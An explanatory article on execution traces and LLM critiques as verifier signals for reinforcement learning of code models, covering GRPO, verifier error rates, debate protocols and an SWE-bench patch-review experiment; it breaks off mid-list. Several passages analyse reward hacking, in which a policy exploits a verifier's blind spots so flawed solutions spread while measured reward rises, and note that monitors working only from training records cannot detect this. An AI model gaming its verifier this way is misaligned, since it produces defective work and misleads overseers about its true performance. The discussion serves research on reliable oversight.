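# Execution traces and LLM critiques as feedback signals for training code and reasoning models

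## What execution traces and critiques are, and where they enter training

Language models that write programs or solve mathematical problems learn much of that skill by reinforcement learning. The model being trained, called the policy, attempts a problem many times. Each attempt is a candidate, which may be a program, a patch or a worked answer. A verifier scores each candidate, and training adjusts the policy to produce high-scoring candidates more often. The verifier may be a test suite, a judge (a language model prompted to grade) or a reward model (a model trained to output a score).

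In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an automatic check, such as a test suite or a comparison with a known answer, supplies the score. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) traces the term to the Tülu 3 training recipe and credits the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with making the approach popular. The reward takes little compute and needs no human annotation. It is usually a single bit that records whether the program passed every test.

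Running a candidate program can produce an execution trace, which is a record of the lines that executed, the values that variables took, the output and any errors. Execution evidence is the broader term for anything learned by running the candidate, from a pass or fail to a full trace. A second model, the critic, can also read the candidate and write a critique, which is text about the candidate's flaws or merits.

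### What a pass or a fail leaves out

Suppose an eighty-line program fails because of one bad line. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm most closely associated with RLVR, samples a group of attempts at the same problem and compares each reward with the group's average. In the simplest version, the advantage of attempt $i$ is

$$A_i = r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G),$$

where $r_i$ is its reward and $G$ the number of attempts. A positive advantage makes the attempt more likely in future and a negative one makes it less likely. As Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, point out, this number is the same for every token of the attempt. The seventy-nine sound lines take the same penalty as the faulty one.

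The reward also omits the reason for the failure. Hübotter and colleagues give an example of the feedback a coding environment can return: a division by zero, the line number, and the last input the program received. A programmer could use that message to go straight to the line, but under ordinary RLVR the policy gets only a zero. If every attempt in the group gets a zero, each reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the problem. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) describes this happening on hard programming tasks where no sampled solution passes all the tests.

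A candidate can pass its tests and still be wrong, because tests cover only some inputs. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) therefore treats a failed check as a counterexample and a passed one as no more than the absence of a counterexample so far. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) argue that the observations available during RLVR are in general insufficient to identify incorrect candidates that pass, so they use separate audits of correctness.

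### One patch, seen four ways

Django is a Python framework for building websites. Its database queries accept an `isnull` condition, which selects the rows where a field is empty if given `True` and the remaining rows if given `False`. In *Prevent using __isnull lookup with non-boolean value*, an entry on Django's public issue tracker, Ericson reported that Django also accepted other values, which worked in simple queries but broke silently in some queries that joined tables. A maintainer, Mariusz Felisiak, agreed that Django should raise an error and sketched a type check, `if not isinstance(self.rhs, bool)`.

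Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, gave this issue to a coding agent running on GPT-5.4. The agent wrote a different guard, `if self.rhs not in (True, False)`, followed by a similar error message. As Real Python's *Python's "in" and "not in" Operators* explains, an `in` expression is true when the value is identical or equal to any item in the collection, and Python treats 1 as equal to `True`. So `1 in (True, False)` is true, the guard doesn't trigger, and the integer 1 is still accepted. The same happens with 0, which equals `False`.

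A reviewer who sees only the issue and the patch will find little to object to unless they remember how Python compares integers with Booleans. The edit is in the right file, the guard is explicit, and the patch includes a new test. Guo and colleagues showed only the issue and the patch to Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model, and asked for five votes, all of which were to accept the patch.

If anything, the agent's own summary makes matters worse. It says the agent "Implemented a minimal fix for __isnull to reject non-boolean RHS values" (RHS is the right-hand side, the value that the programmer passes). This is testimony, which is what the author of a candidate says about it, including any test output the author reports. A reviewer who relied on this sentence would believe that the patch rejects non-boolean values, which it fails to do, though nothing in the record suggests that the agent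 knew this. The agent had written a test that passed the value 1 and expected an error, but the test never ran, for reasons unrelated to the patch. If it had run, it should have failed and revealed the flaw.

Now suppose the reviewer runs a query with `isnull=1` and no error appears. A full trace would show that the guard's condition was false, the line that raises the error never ran, and the function built an ordinary `IS NULL` clause from the value 1. The trace contains both the location and the cause of the fault, but only a reader who knows that the issue called for an error can recognise them. To anyone else, the query looks like a success. A test supplies the missing knowledge by pairing the input with the expected behaviour.

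In the experiment, Llama-3.1-8B got its execution evidence in that form. Guo and colleagues ran the benchmark's official hidden test, which the agent could not see and which decides whether the patch counts as correct. Given a report that the test had failed, the reviewer rejected the patch in all five votes. Guo and colleagues call such evidence grounded because it rests on a check that the reviewing side ran itself. The same words, "test failed", are only testimony when they come from the agent's log.

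A critique that named the flaw might read: "The guard uses tuple membership, and 1 equals `True` in Python, so 1 passes; check the type instead." It gives the cause and the remedy without needing a working test environment, but it is still only a model's assertion. The closest thing to it in the experiment was the review software's note that Boolean tuple membership "can be surprising for 0/1". That note came with less relevant ones, such as a warning that the patch modified a test file. Given these notes, the reviewer again rejected the patch five times out of five, but Guo and colleagues caution that similar warnings also appear on correct patches. The imagined critique is valuable because it names an input, the number 1, that someone can test.

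Felisiak later decided that Django should begin with a deprecation warning and turn it into an error only in version 4.0, because he could imagine many people using 1 and 0. The test in Debian's copy of Django accordingly passes the value 1 and expects the warning. If the benchmark's test does the same, it would also fail Felisiak's original type check, which raises the error that the issue asked for. Guo and colleagues attribute the failure only to 1 being equal to `True`. The agent's patch is defective under either explanation, but a bare "fail" would not distinguish it from a patch that did exactly what the issue asked.

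### Where the extra information enters

The most direct use of a trace or a critique is as input to the verifier. *From Code to Courtroom* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025) defines a judge as a function. It takes the kind of comparison to make, the criteria, the item to judge and, optionally, a reference solution, and returns a result such as a score or a ranking, with an optional explanation and optional suggestions for improvement. An execution trace is an additional input to that function. A critique can be an input from another model, or the judge can write one before reaching its verdict. The policy receives only the reward, which the extra input may or may not have made more accurate.

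Traces can also be used to train a verifier that later judges programs without running them. *ExecuCritic* (2026) extracts the type of failure from the trace (a syntax error, a failed assertion, a timeout, an import error or a crash) and trains a critic to predict that type, along with the verdict, from the problem and the program.

Alternatively, the policy itself reads the text and tries again. In *ExecCritic* (2026), a separate system with a similar name, a repair agent revises its patch over several rounds, seeing the output of one test each time but never the test's source code. *SCOPE* (2026) gives the coding model a critique of its draft and rewards the critic partly on whether the critique helps that model reach a correct program. Hübotter and colleagues instead show the feedback to a copy of the policy, which writes nothing new but recalculates the probability of each token in the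 original attempt. Training penalizes the tokens that became less probable, which turns the written feedback into a score for each token.

Another way to assign credit within an answer is to reward individual steps. Gupta and Joshi describe process reward models, which are verifiers that score single reasoning steps instead of whole answers. This suits mathematical derivations, where each line follows from the last, better than programs, where a line can be harmless until a later line depends on it. Step rewards are easy to confuse with graded rewards for a whole program. *RLPF* (2026), for instance, gives a failed attempt −0.05 if it contains no extractable program, 0 if the program does not compile, 0.05 if it crashes and 0.10 if it runs but prints the wrong output. Failed attempts in a group can then receive different rewards, which gives the policy a signal to learn from, but each program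 still gets a single number that doesn't show which line earned it.

Finally, a person may read the trace or critique. Before RLVR, the standard method was to collect human judgements of a model's answers and train a reward model on them, and people still grade work that no test suite covers. A critique can point graders to a bug they would have missed, and a trace can save them from working through the program's execution mentally. Guo and colleagues cite two earlier works on critics, *Self-Critiquing Models for Assisting Human Evaluators* (2022) and *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). The graders' decisions affect the policy indirectly, through the reward model trained on them.

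How much damage a mistake can do depends on where the feedback enters training. If the policy revises its code using a mistaken critique, it may waste an attempt, but the tests still set the reward. If a judge bases its score on the same critique, the reward itself is wrong.

### False acceptance and false rejection

A verifier can go wrong by approving a wrong candidate, which is a false acceptance, or by rejecting a correct one, which is a false rejection. Gupta and Joshi write the two rates as

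$$\rho^+ = P(\tilde{r}=1 \mid r^*=0), \qquad \rho^- = P(\tilde{r}=0 \mid r^*=1),$$

where $r^*$ is the reward that the designer intended and $\tilde{r}$ the one that the verifier gave. The share of wrong candidates that the verifier rejects, its catch rate, is $1-\rho^+$.

If errors are random, false acceptances and false rejections look interchangeable. A wrong candidate receives an average reward of $\rho^+$, the false acceptance rate, and a correct one receives $1-\rho^-$, where $\rho^-$ is the false rejection rate. GRPO subtracts the group average, so the training signal depends on the gap between these rewards, $J = 1-\rho^+-\rho^-$. A verifier with a false acceptance rate of 0.2 and a false rejection rate of 0.1 leaves a gap of 0.7, as does one with the rates swapped. In both cases, the policy gets 70% of the signal that a perfect verifier would give.

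Verifier errors are seldom random. They usually depend on some property of the candidate, such as notation that the checker can't parse or a failure on a case that the tests don't cover, and a policy can learn to reproduce that property. If one of eight wrong attempts at a problem passes the tests, the average reward is 1/8, so the accepted attempt has an advantage of +7/8 and the other seven have −1/8 each. Training then makes that kind of wrong solution more likely. More of them appear in the next batch, pass for the same reason, and are reinforced again. This is one way reward hacking arises, in which a policy raises its measured reward by exploiting the verifier's errors instead of doing the task better.

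If one of the eight attempts is correct but the verifier rejects all eight, every reward is zero and the policy does not change. It misses a chance to learn from the correct attempt, but it learns nothing false. A false rejection does more harm when other correct attempts in the group pass, because the rejected attempt then scores below the group average and training pushes the policy away from it. The policy can unlearn a valid way of writing its answers as a result. Training still moves it towards correct attempts, provided the verifier has not also accepted incorrect ones.

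This does not show that false rejections are always less harmful than false approvals. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) warns that differences between runs with swapped error rates do not establish a general preference, partly because swapping the rates also changes the verifier's overall accuracy unless right and wrong candidates are equally common. On hard problems, wrong candidates are more common. Suppose that 90 of 100 candidates are wrong and both error rates are 10%. The verifier approves nine wrong candidates and nine correct ones, so half of its approvals are mistakes. It rejects 81 wrong candidates and one correct one, so its rejections are almost always right.

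The direction of a checker's errors can matter as much as their number. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) considers a checker that accepts numerical answers within some margin of the true value. If the margin extends only upwards, the checker accepts fewer wrong answers than it would with a margin on both sides, but they are all too high. A policy trained with it can therefore learn to overestimate.

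## What theory says a signal derived from the candidate can add

A program, its input and the software it runs on together determine every line of the execution trace. A reader with all three and unlimited time could work out the trace by hand, and so would learn nothing from being given it. If traces improve a verifier's decisions, it can't be because they contain new facts about the program.

A trace saves the model some computation. A model reading the Django guard `if self.rhs not in (True, False)` has to work out what Python does with the value 1, unless it has a trace where it can look up the result.

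A test adds information about what the programmer wanted, which cannot be computed from the program alone. In the Django case, the test added the information that the issue called for an error.

Running code can also reveal facts about the environment, such as the installed version of a library or the contents of the rest of the repository. A reviewer can't derive these from the patch alone. A stronger model benefits less from having computation done for it, because it can do more of the work itself, but even a stronger model can't work out the user's wishes or the state of a particular machine from the program.

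A critique mostly saves the judge computation, because the critic has already searched for a flaw and the judge need only check the one it reports. It also adds outside knowledge if the critic understands the task or the library better than the judge does, and facts about the environment if the critic has run code. Unlike a trace, a critique may be false. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that critics helped only when they were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked their claims instead of taking the critics' word for them.

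### How much a verdict, an output and a trace can reveal

Adnan and Kuhn (2026), in *On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures*, compare these signals in bits. They suppose that a program has one faulty line, $L$, and that the reader does not know which line it is. The reader's initial uncertainty is the entropy $H(L)$, which equals $\log_2 n$ bits if all $n$ lines are equally likely. Feedback $o$ reduces that uncertainty by the mutual information

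$$I(L;o) = H(L) - H(L \mid o).$$

The faulty line affects the trace $\tau$, the final state of the trace is the output $y$, and comparing $y$ with the expected output gives the verdict $b$. Each step along this chain can lose information about $L$ but can't create any, so

$$I(L;b) \le I(L;y) \le I(L;\tau).$$

Suppose a function should add up the even numbers in a list, and for the list 1, 2, 3, 4 it returns 4 instead of 6. A pass/fail verdict shows only that the function failed. The output narrows down the possible faults, but at least two would produce it. The function may be adding the odd numbers, or it may be starting its loop too late and missing the 2. A trace distinguishes these faults because the running total goes from 0 to 1 to 4 in the first case and straight from 0 to 4 in the second.

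Finding the faulty line among 32 equally likely ones takes 5 bits of information. A pass/fail result carries at most 1 bit, so at best it halves the number of possible lines to 16. It often carries less. If a fault in any of the 32 lines would make the test fail, the failure doesn't help locate the fault.

Trial and error is slower still. Adnan and Kuhn consider 1,000 possible edits, only one of which is right, so identifying it takes about 10 bits of information. Trying one edit yields 0.011 bits on average, and a failed attempt yields only 0.0014 bits because 999 possibilities remain. A policy that receives only zero rewards on a hard problem is in much the same position and has to rely on what it already knows to choose a better attempt.

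How much a trace adds also depends on how the program fails. When a program crashes, it has broken one of the interpreter's rules, for example by using an index out of range, and the interpreter usually reports a line close to the fault. An assertion in a test checks that the output equals an expected value. It fails only if the faulty line runs and produces a wrong value that affects the output, possibly after passing through many correct lines. The error message then names the line in the test, wherever the fault is in the program. Adnan and Kuhn therefore expect traces to add most after assertion failures.

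Their inequality applies only to a reader with limited computation who is unsure what the program does when it runs. The program and the test together determine the trace, so a reader who had both and unlimited computation would learn nothing from any of the three signals. The argument also assumes that there is a faulty line to find. A program built on the wrong algorithm may have none, in which case its trace accurately records a program doing the wrong thing.

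### Information that a limited reader can use

Without a trace, a model looking for a fault has to simulate the program. If it gets each step right with probability 0.98, independently of the others, it gets through 50 steps without a mistake about 36% of the time and 200 steps less than 2% of the time. With a per-step probability of 0.999, it gets through 50 steps 95% of the time but 1,000 steps only 37% of the time. A better model can handle longer runs before a trace becomes worth having, but it still needs one when runs are long enough.

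*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines information in a way that accounts for the reader's computational limits. Its motivating example is a set of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. By the standard definition, the messages contain a great deal of information about the opponent's plans, since unlimited computation could decrypt them, but they are useless to anyone who can't break the code.

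The definition starts with a family $\mathcal{V}$ of prediction rules that the reader is able to apply. Let $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$ be the lowest average error, measured as the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true answer, that any rule in the family achieves when predicting $Y$ from $X$. Let $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing)$ be the lowest error without $X$. The usable information, also called $\mathcal{V}$-information, is the improvement:

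$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X).$$

This equals ordinary mutual information if the family contains every possible rule, but if the family is limited, computation can create usable information, as decryption does. Running a program does something similar for a judge. The trace adds no information to the program in the ordinary sense, but it puts the program's contents in a form the judge can use.

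The same theory explains why a longer trace can help less than a short one. Xu and colleagues prove that usable information is never negative, but their proof requires the family to include rules that ignore the input, a condition they call optional ignorance. This condition doesn't guarantee a rule that uses the first page of a trace and ignores the other thirty, so adding those pages can reduce what the reader extracts.

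An actual model is also a single rule, which may be far from the best in its family. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that usable information can be negative on an individual case, meaning that the model would have done better to ignore the input. Suppose a judge thinks a candidate is as likely to be wrong as right, then reads a long trace and lowers the probability that it is wrong to 20%. If the candidate is in fact wrong, the trace provided $\log_2(0.2/0.5)$, or about −1.3 bits, of usable information. In Adnan and Kuhn's repair experiments, models given one trace fixed more programs than models given a trace for every failing test.

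### How a verifier's errors change the training signal

Extra evidence given to a verifier affects training only by changing which candidates it approves. Let $p$ be the share of the policy's candidates that are correct, $a$ the probability that the verifier approves a correct one, and $b$ the probability that it approves a wrong one. In the earlier notation, $a$ is $1-\rho^-$ and $b$ is $\rho^+$, so $a-b$ is the gap $J$. The expected reward is

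$$\mathbb{E}[r] = ap + b(1-p) = b + (a-b)\,p.$$

If $a$ and $b$ are constants, the policy affects the expected reward only through $p$, so the training gradient is $(a-b)$ times the gradient of the true success rate. When $a$ exceeds $b$, a smaller gap slows learning. If $a$ equals $b$, the gradient is zero, and if $b$ exceeds $a$, training makes the policy worse. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive these three regimes for GRPO and reproduce the boundary between them by corrupting rewards on Python tasks. Their model predicts that any positive gap eventually leads to the same accuracy as a perfect verifier.

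Suppose that 10% of the candidates for a hard problem are correct, $a$ is 0.9 and $b$ is 0.2. Of every 100 candidates, 9 of the 10 correct ones and 18 of the 90 wrong ones receive the reward, so only a third of the rewarded candidates are correct. Training still moves in the right direction, because the average reward is 0.27, and correct candidates on average receive 0.63 more than that while wrong ones receive 0.07 less.

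With these error rates, the simplest version of GRPO kept 70% of the signal. The standard version also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. That standard deviation would be 0.30 with a perfect verifier, which would reward 10% of the candidates, but it is 0.44 with this one, which rewards 27%. After the division, the policy gets about 47% of the signal that a perfect verifier would provide.

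A trace or a critique could improve this verifier by raising $a$ or lowering $b$. Either raising $a$ to 1 or lowering $b$ to 0.1 would widen the gap to 0.8. But raising $a$ would make 36% of rewarded candidates correct and give 53% of the perfect signal after GRPO's division, while lowering $b$ would give 50% and 62%. When most candidates are wrong, evidence that helps the verifier reject wrong candidates is therefore more useful than evidence that helps it accept correct ones.

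This analysis assumes that $a$ and $b$ stay fixed as the policy changes, but under reward hacking they change too. In the example, suppose the wrong candidates that pass all share a flaw the verifier never detects, and the other wrong candidates always fail. A candidate with the flaw then earns the reward every time, while a correct candidate earns it nine times in ten.

Rad and colleagues describe GRPO with replicator equations, in which each kind of candidate becomes more or less common depending on how its reward compares with the average. In a simple model of this kind, correct candidates rise from 10% to about 26% of the total, then decline towards zero as flawed ones take over, while the average reward rises throughout. The decline begins when $b$ reaches $a$, at 0.9.

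Moya and colleagues give a general condition for this turn, assuming a verifier that accepts every correct candidate. If the verifier accepts a share $m$ of all candidates, and a share $q$ of those are wrong, the true success rate is $m(1-q)$. It falls while the reward rises whenever

$$m\,\dot{q} > (1-q)\,\dot{m},$$

where the dots denote rates of change. In words, the loss from accepted candidates becoming worse outweighs the gain from more candidates being accepted.

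They prove that the training record can't expose accepted errors by comparing two cases with the same verifier. In one, every accepted candidate is correct, and in the other, some are wrong. The prompts, candidates and rewards are identical in both, so no monitor working from them can distinguish the two. The argument also applies to a trace if the monitor could compute it from a recorded candidate, but not to an audit, which brings in outside knowledge. The proof makes the strong assumption that the monitor knows nothing about the task beyond the verifier's verdicts, whereas a judge that has read and understood the task can rule out many possibilities.

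A positive average gap can also hide particular errors. With the weak test suite in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), wrong solutions did not become more common overall, but close to half of the reward given because of gaps in the tests went to code with real bugs.

### Selection pressure in a small testbed

Best-of-$N$ selection samples $N$ candidates and keeps the one the verifier scores highest, so it exploits the verifier's errors without any training. Increasing $N$ raises the chance of finding a good program, but also of finding a bad one that the verifier overrates.

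Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, measured this effect in a testbed small enough to run on a laptop. Each task has a hidden program made of four operations, drawn from six: add 1, subtract 1, double, triple, negate and square. A candidate's true score is the share of eight input-output pairs that it reproduces when run. The shallow verifier is a linear model that predicts this score without running the program, using the program's length and counts of single operations and adjacent pairs. They fitted it to 1,000 scored programs for each task.

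Soundness here is the average true score of the candidates chosen by the verifier, divided by the average true score of those chosen by execution. At $N=1$ there is only one candidate, so the ratio is 1.00. Averaged over 60 tasks, the ratio fell to 0.64 at $N=16$, 0.40 at 128, 0.31 at 512 and 0.13 at 2,048.

Selection by execution raised the true score from 0.079 to 0.831. With the shallow verifier, the true score peaked near $N=512$ and then fell to 0.104 at $N=2{,}048$, only slightly better than a random program, even though the verifier's predictions kept rising. Execution has an advantage in this testbed because the eight pairs it checks also define the true score, whereas a real test suite covers only some of what its users want.

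Random scoring errors would not produce such a peak. Reddy M and Karmakar prove that if the verifier's score and the true score follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $\rho$, the expected gain from selection is $\rho$ times the gain from selecting by the true score. This gain, measured in standard deviations, grows roughly as $\rho\sqrt{2\ln N}$. A verifier with a correlation of 0.5 would therefore get half the available gain at every $N$, and its choices would keep improving as $N$ grows. A decline requires programs that the verifier systematically overrates. Such programs may be absent from a small sample but appear in a large one.

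The decline did not recur when Reddy M and Karmakar repeated the experiment with about ten billion possible programs. The true score of the shallow verifier's choices levelled off at about 0.19, though the verifier's soundness still fell from 0.94 to 0.32 at $N=4{,}096$. At that point, a stronger learned verifier was still finding better programs, and its soundness was 0.59. In these tests, more selection always widened the gap between the verifier and execution, but it made the chosen programs worse only in the experiment with fewer possible programs.

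### Refuting a program and confirming it

To lower $b$, a verifier has to catch wrong candidates that currently pass. Passing the tests shows only that no test has produced a counterexample yet. A program that fails on 1% of inputs has a 37% chance of passing 100 randomly chosen tests, and it takes about 300 tests to bring that chance below 5%.

Ordinary tests can miss many faulty programs. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that gave HumanEval, a widely used set of Python problems, 80 times as many tests, which lowered the measured pass rates of the same programs by up to 28.9%.

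A failing test proves only that the program and the test are inconsistent, so it shows that the program is wrong only if the test is right. Gupta and Joshi report errors affecting 11% of HumanEval's reference solutions, and Django's maintainer changed his mind about whether `isnull=1` should raise an error immediately.

When a program passes a test, the trace adds detail about its run on that input but doesn't show how it behaves on others. The trace may still suggest what to test next, for instance by showing that a branch never ran. If a critique names an input that may fail, like the one imagined for the Django patch, the verifier can run the program on it. A demonstrably wrong output then shows that the program is faulty, regardless of how reliable the critic is.

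### The case for a critic

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) propose training two models to argue against each other in front of a human judge. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they regard as an empirical claim that may be true in some settings and false in others.

They support it with an analogy to computational complexity. A judge who has to answer questions alone can handle only those with a fast method of solution, the class P. If a model supplies an answer, the judge can also handle problems whose solutions are quick to check, the class NP. The claim that a program works on every input generally has no such quick check. With a critic, the policy can propose a program $x$, the critic an input $y$, and the judge need only apply a check $H$ to that pair:

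$$\exists x\, \forall y\; H(x,y).$$

The formula means that some program passes the check on every input. Further rounds of reply extend the range of questions up to PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a moderate amount of memory, however long the computation takes. These results assume perfect play, so the critic finds a failing input whenever one exists.

The theory also shows how a trace and a critique can be combined. For a long deterministic calculation, Irving and colleagues have one model state the results at the midpoint and the end. A second model picks the half it claims is wrong, and the two repeat the process on that half until they disagree about a single step, which the judge checks. A calculation of a million steps needs about 20 rounds.

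*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a later scheme in which one model writes down every intermediate value and the other points to one alleged error. The judge reads the location, the disputed value and the two inputs to that step. For a calculation built from $s$ elementary logical operations, the judge reads at most $\log_2 s + 3$ bits, or 23 bits for about a million operations. The judge doesn't have to trust whoever wrote the trace, because the critic can point to any false step. The scheme is more useful for written reasoning than for programs, since an interpreter can produce a reliable trace of a program without a debate.

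Disputes about code may still depend on facts outside the program. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) imagine a reviewing model that claims a function returns the wrong value for some input. The coding model answers by tracing the function. The reviewer disputes one step, a call to a library, and the coding model cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the production system uses a different version. The judge can settle the argument by checking the version number, without understanding the whole patch.

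### Flaws that neither side can find

A critic may know that an argument is wrong without being able to say where. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports this problem in test debates between people on physics questions, where a dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a very large number that is known not to be prime but is extremely hard to factor. A dishonest debater claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factors because it has none below some number $X$ and none above $X$. At least one of those statements is false, but an opponent who could reliably tell which one could also factor the number. The honest debater can say only that there is an error somewhere, and a dishonest opponent could make the same complaint about a sound proof. Barnes and Christiano don't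 think this example would defeat a debate, since the judge might learn that factoring is the harder problem, but they found no such clue in their physics arguments.

They conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough for a random search to find any flaw, or robust enough to remain correct despite a few flaws. By the same reasoning, a critic's failure to find a bug in a large patch is weak evidence that the patch is correct.

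*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) gives protocols in which the honest side can win with limited computation. However, according to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the debaters must write out the full argument. For a patch, that would mean documenting how and why every part works.

Prover-estimator debate tries to avoid that problem by having the critic, called the estimator, assign probabilities instead of naming the false subclaim. The prover breaks its claim into subclaims, and the estimator gives a probability for each. The prover then chooses a subclaim to pursue and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither side can tell which. The estimator gives each a 10% chance of being false. The subclaim the prover chooses is probably true, so the estimate is off by only 0.1, and after another round of the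 same tactic the error is about 0.01. The prover's reward is proportional to these errors, so it gains very little by hiding the flaw.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover with comparable computing effort. They also prove that an honest prover can win, but this proof requires a stable argument, meaning that if each subclaim is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$, the conclusion changes with probability at most $\rho\varepsilon$. Here $\rho$ measures sensitivity and is unrelated to the correlation above. They corrected this definition in 2026 after finding an error in the original main theorem.

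Their example of a stable argument is a claim that most studies support a drug. If two-thirds do, a quarter of those would have to be wrong to remove the majority, which gives $\rho=4$. A derivation that needs all 50 of its steps to hold is far less stable, with $\rho=50$, because an error in any step can overturn the conclusion. The reward guaranteed to an honest prover in a debate with $d$ levels is $1/\rho^{d+1}$, so it shrinks quickly as arguments become less stable.

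The protocol therefore rejects some correct arguments along with the obfuscated ones. For code, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that the prover supply reliable test coverage, so that the evidence as a whole remains convincing even when the estimator has low confidence in any single test.

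## Verifiers with and without the results of running the code

To measure what execution evidence adds, an experimenter can keep the verifier the same and change only its input. Guo and colleagues did this with 154 attempts by GPT-5.4 to resolve issues from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real issues from open-source Python projects. The Django patch was one of these attempts. Each issue has two sets of official tests. The fail-to-pass tests fail on the original code and should pass once a patch resolves the issue. The pass-to-pass tests check that the patch hasn't broken anything that already worked.

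Guo and colleagues removed any tests the agent had added and ran both official test sets on every attempt. By this standard, 53 attempts were correct and 101 were defective. Of the defective ones, 76 left out a required branch, check or piece of implementation, 9 broke something that had worked, and 16 changed no code at all.

Six language models, ranging from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4.1, then reviewed the attempts. Each model voted "accept", "reject" or "uncertain" five times, and the majority vote became its decision. A tie counted as uncertain.

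### The same reviewers with different evidence

When the reviewer models saw only the issue and the patch, they approved nearly everything. On the 32 Django attempts that Guo and colleagues used to design the experiment, Llama-8B accepted all nine patches with omissions, and GPT-4.1's catch rate was 0.27. False rejections were close to zero. A patch shows the lines that changed, so a reviewer has to infer that another line should have changed too.

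Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B caught only 17% of omissions when it read the full record of the agent's session, including its steps, command output and closing summary. For each of the six reviewers, another input gave a better balance between catching defects and accepting correct patches.

Guo and colleagues also wrote software that organised the material into notes. It matched the changed code to the requirements, listed work that might be missing and flagged possible risks, but it ran no checks. The notes raised both the catch rate and the false rejection rate. On the Django attempts, GPT-4.1 with the notes caught 91% of defects but rejected 86% of correct patches.

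Accurate notes helped the reviewers catch faulty patches. In a separate test, Guo and colleagues deleted one working branch from each of 15 correct patches and told the reviewer what was missing. GPT-4.1's catch rate rose from 0.53 to 1.00 and Llama-8B's from 0.07 to 1.00, while an empty section in the same format did not produce the gain. But the software had no way to separate its correct warnings from its false ones. It attached warnings to a correct PHP patch because the patch edited a test file and contained words such as "array" and "echo" that also appeared in the issue.

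Finally, the reviewers saw the official test results. Guo and colleagues tried two formats, with and without the unchecked risk notes, and used the Django attempts to choose one for each reviewer. They then tested those choices on the other 122 attempts, of which 90 were defective and 32 correct.

The table also gives the gap $J = a-b$, the share of a perfect verifier's signal that would reach the policy if the verdicts served as rewards. Guo and colleagues don't report this gap, but it follows from their rates. If an uncertain verdict counts as not rejected, then

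$$a-b = (1-\text{false rejection}) - (1-\text{catch}) = \text{catch} - \text{false rejection}.$$

| Reviewer | Catch, unchecked notes | False rejection, unchecked notes | Gap | Catch, official results | False rejection, official results | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.70 | 0.75 | −0.05 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.03 | 0.96 | 0.09 | 0.87 |
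| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.43 | 0.44 | −0.01 | 0.91 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

With unchecked notes, GPT-4.1 rejected 69% of the defective patches but also 62% of the correct ones. A policy trained on those verdicts would get about 7% of the signal. Llama-8B's verdicts would push the policy slightly in the wrong direction. Because the sample had only 32 correct patches, none of the six gaps between these two rejection rates in that condition is clearly different from zero.

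With official results, five of the six reviewers improved on both rates, and GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-4.1 judged every attempt correctly. Qwen-2.5-72B caught far more defects but still rejected nearly half of the correct patches. Changing the evidence affected accuracy much more than changing the reviewer or collecting more votes. Larger models were not consistently better, and raising the number of votes from five to eleven changed the share of correct decisions by one to three percentage points on average.

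The pattern held for other agents and languages. On 59 attempts by Gemini-2.5-Pro, the three reviewers tested with official results caught all 44 defective attempts, and the only false rejection was by Llama-8B. Guo and colleagues also collected 61 correct patches from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, many of them in languages other than Python. The three reviewers accepted 12, 5 and 7 of these when given unchecked notes, and 49, 61 and 61 when given official results.

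These figures are an upper bound. Reviewers saw the results of the same test run that had determined whether the patch counted as correct, so a reviewer could get a perfect score by repeating the result. The experiment shows that most of these models will follow a decisive test result when they get one, but not that they can review code well. Outside a benchmark, nobody has the official tests for a new issue.

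The official tests are not always right either. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, cites a study by Wang, Pradel and Liu which found that many patches that pass SWE-bench's tests behave differently from the developers' fix. Human judgement can't easily replace the tests. In *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework* (2025), developers who assessed patches independently had low agreement (a Fleiss's kappa of 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Their agreement improved substantially once they shared a list of what each fix had to do.

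### Replacing the official tests

To see how much of this improvement is available without official tests, Guo and colleagues built a review process that tries cheap checks first and stops as soon as one gives a verdict:

1. If the attempt changes no code, reject it.
2. If a static check, which analyses code without running it, finds an error that the patch introduced, reject the patch. An example is a name that the patch uses but never defines.
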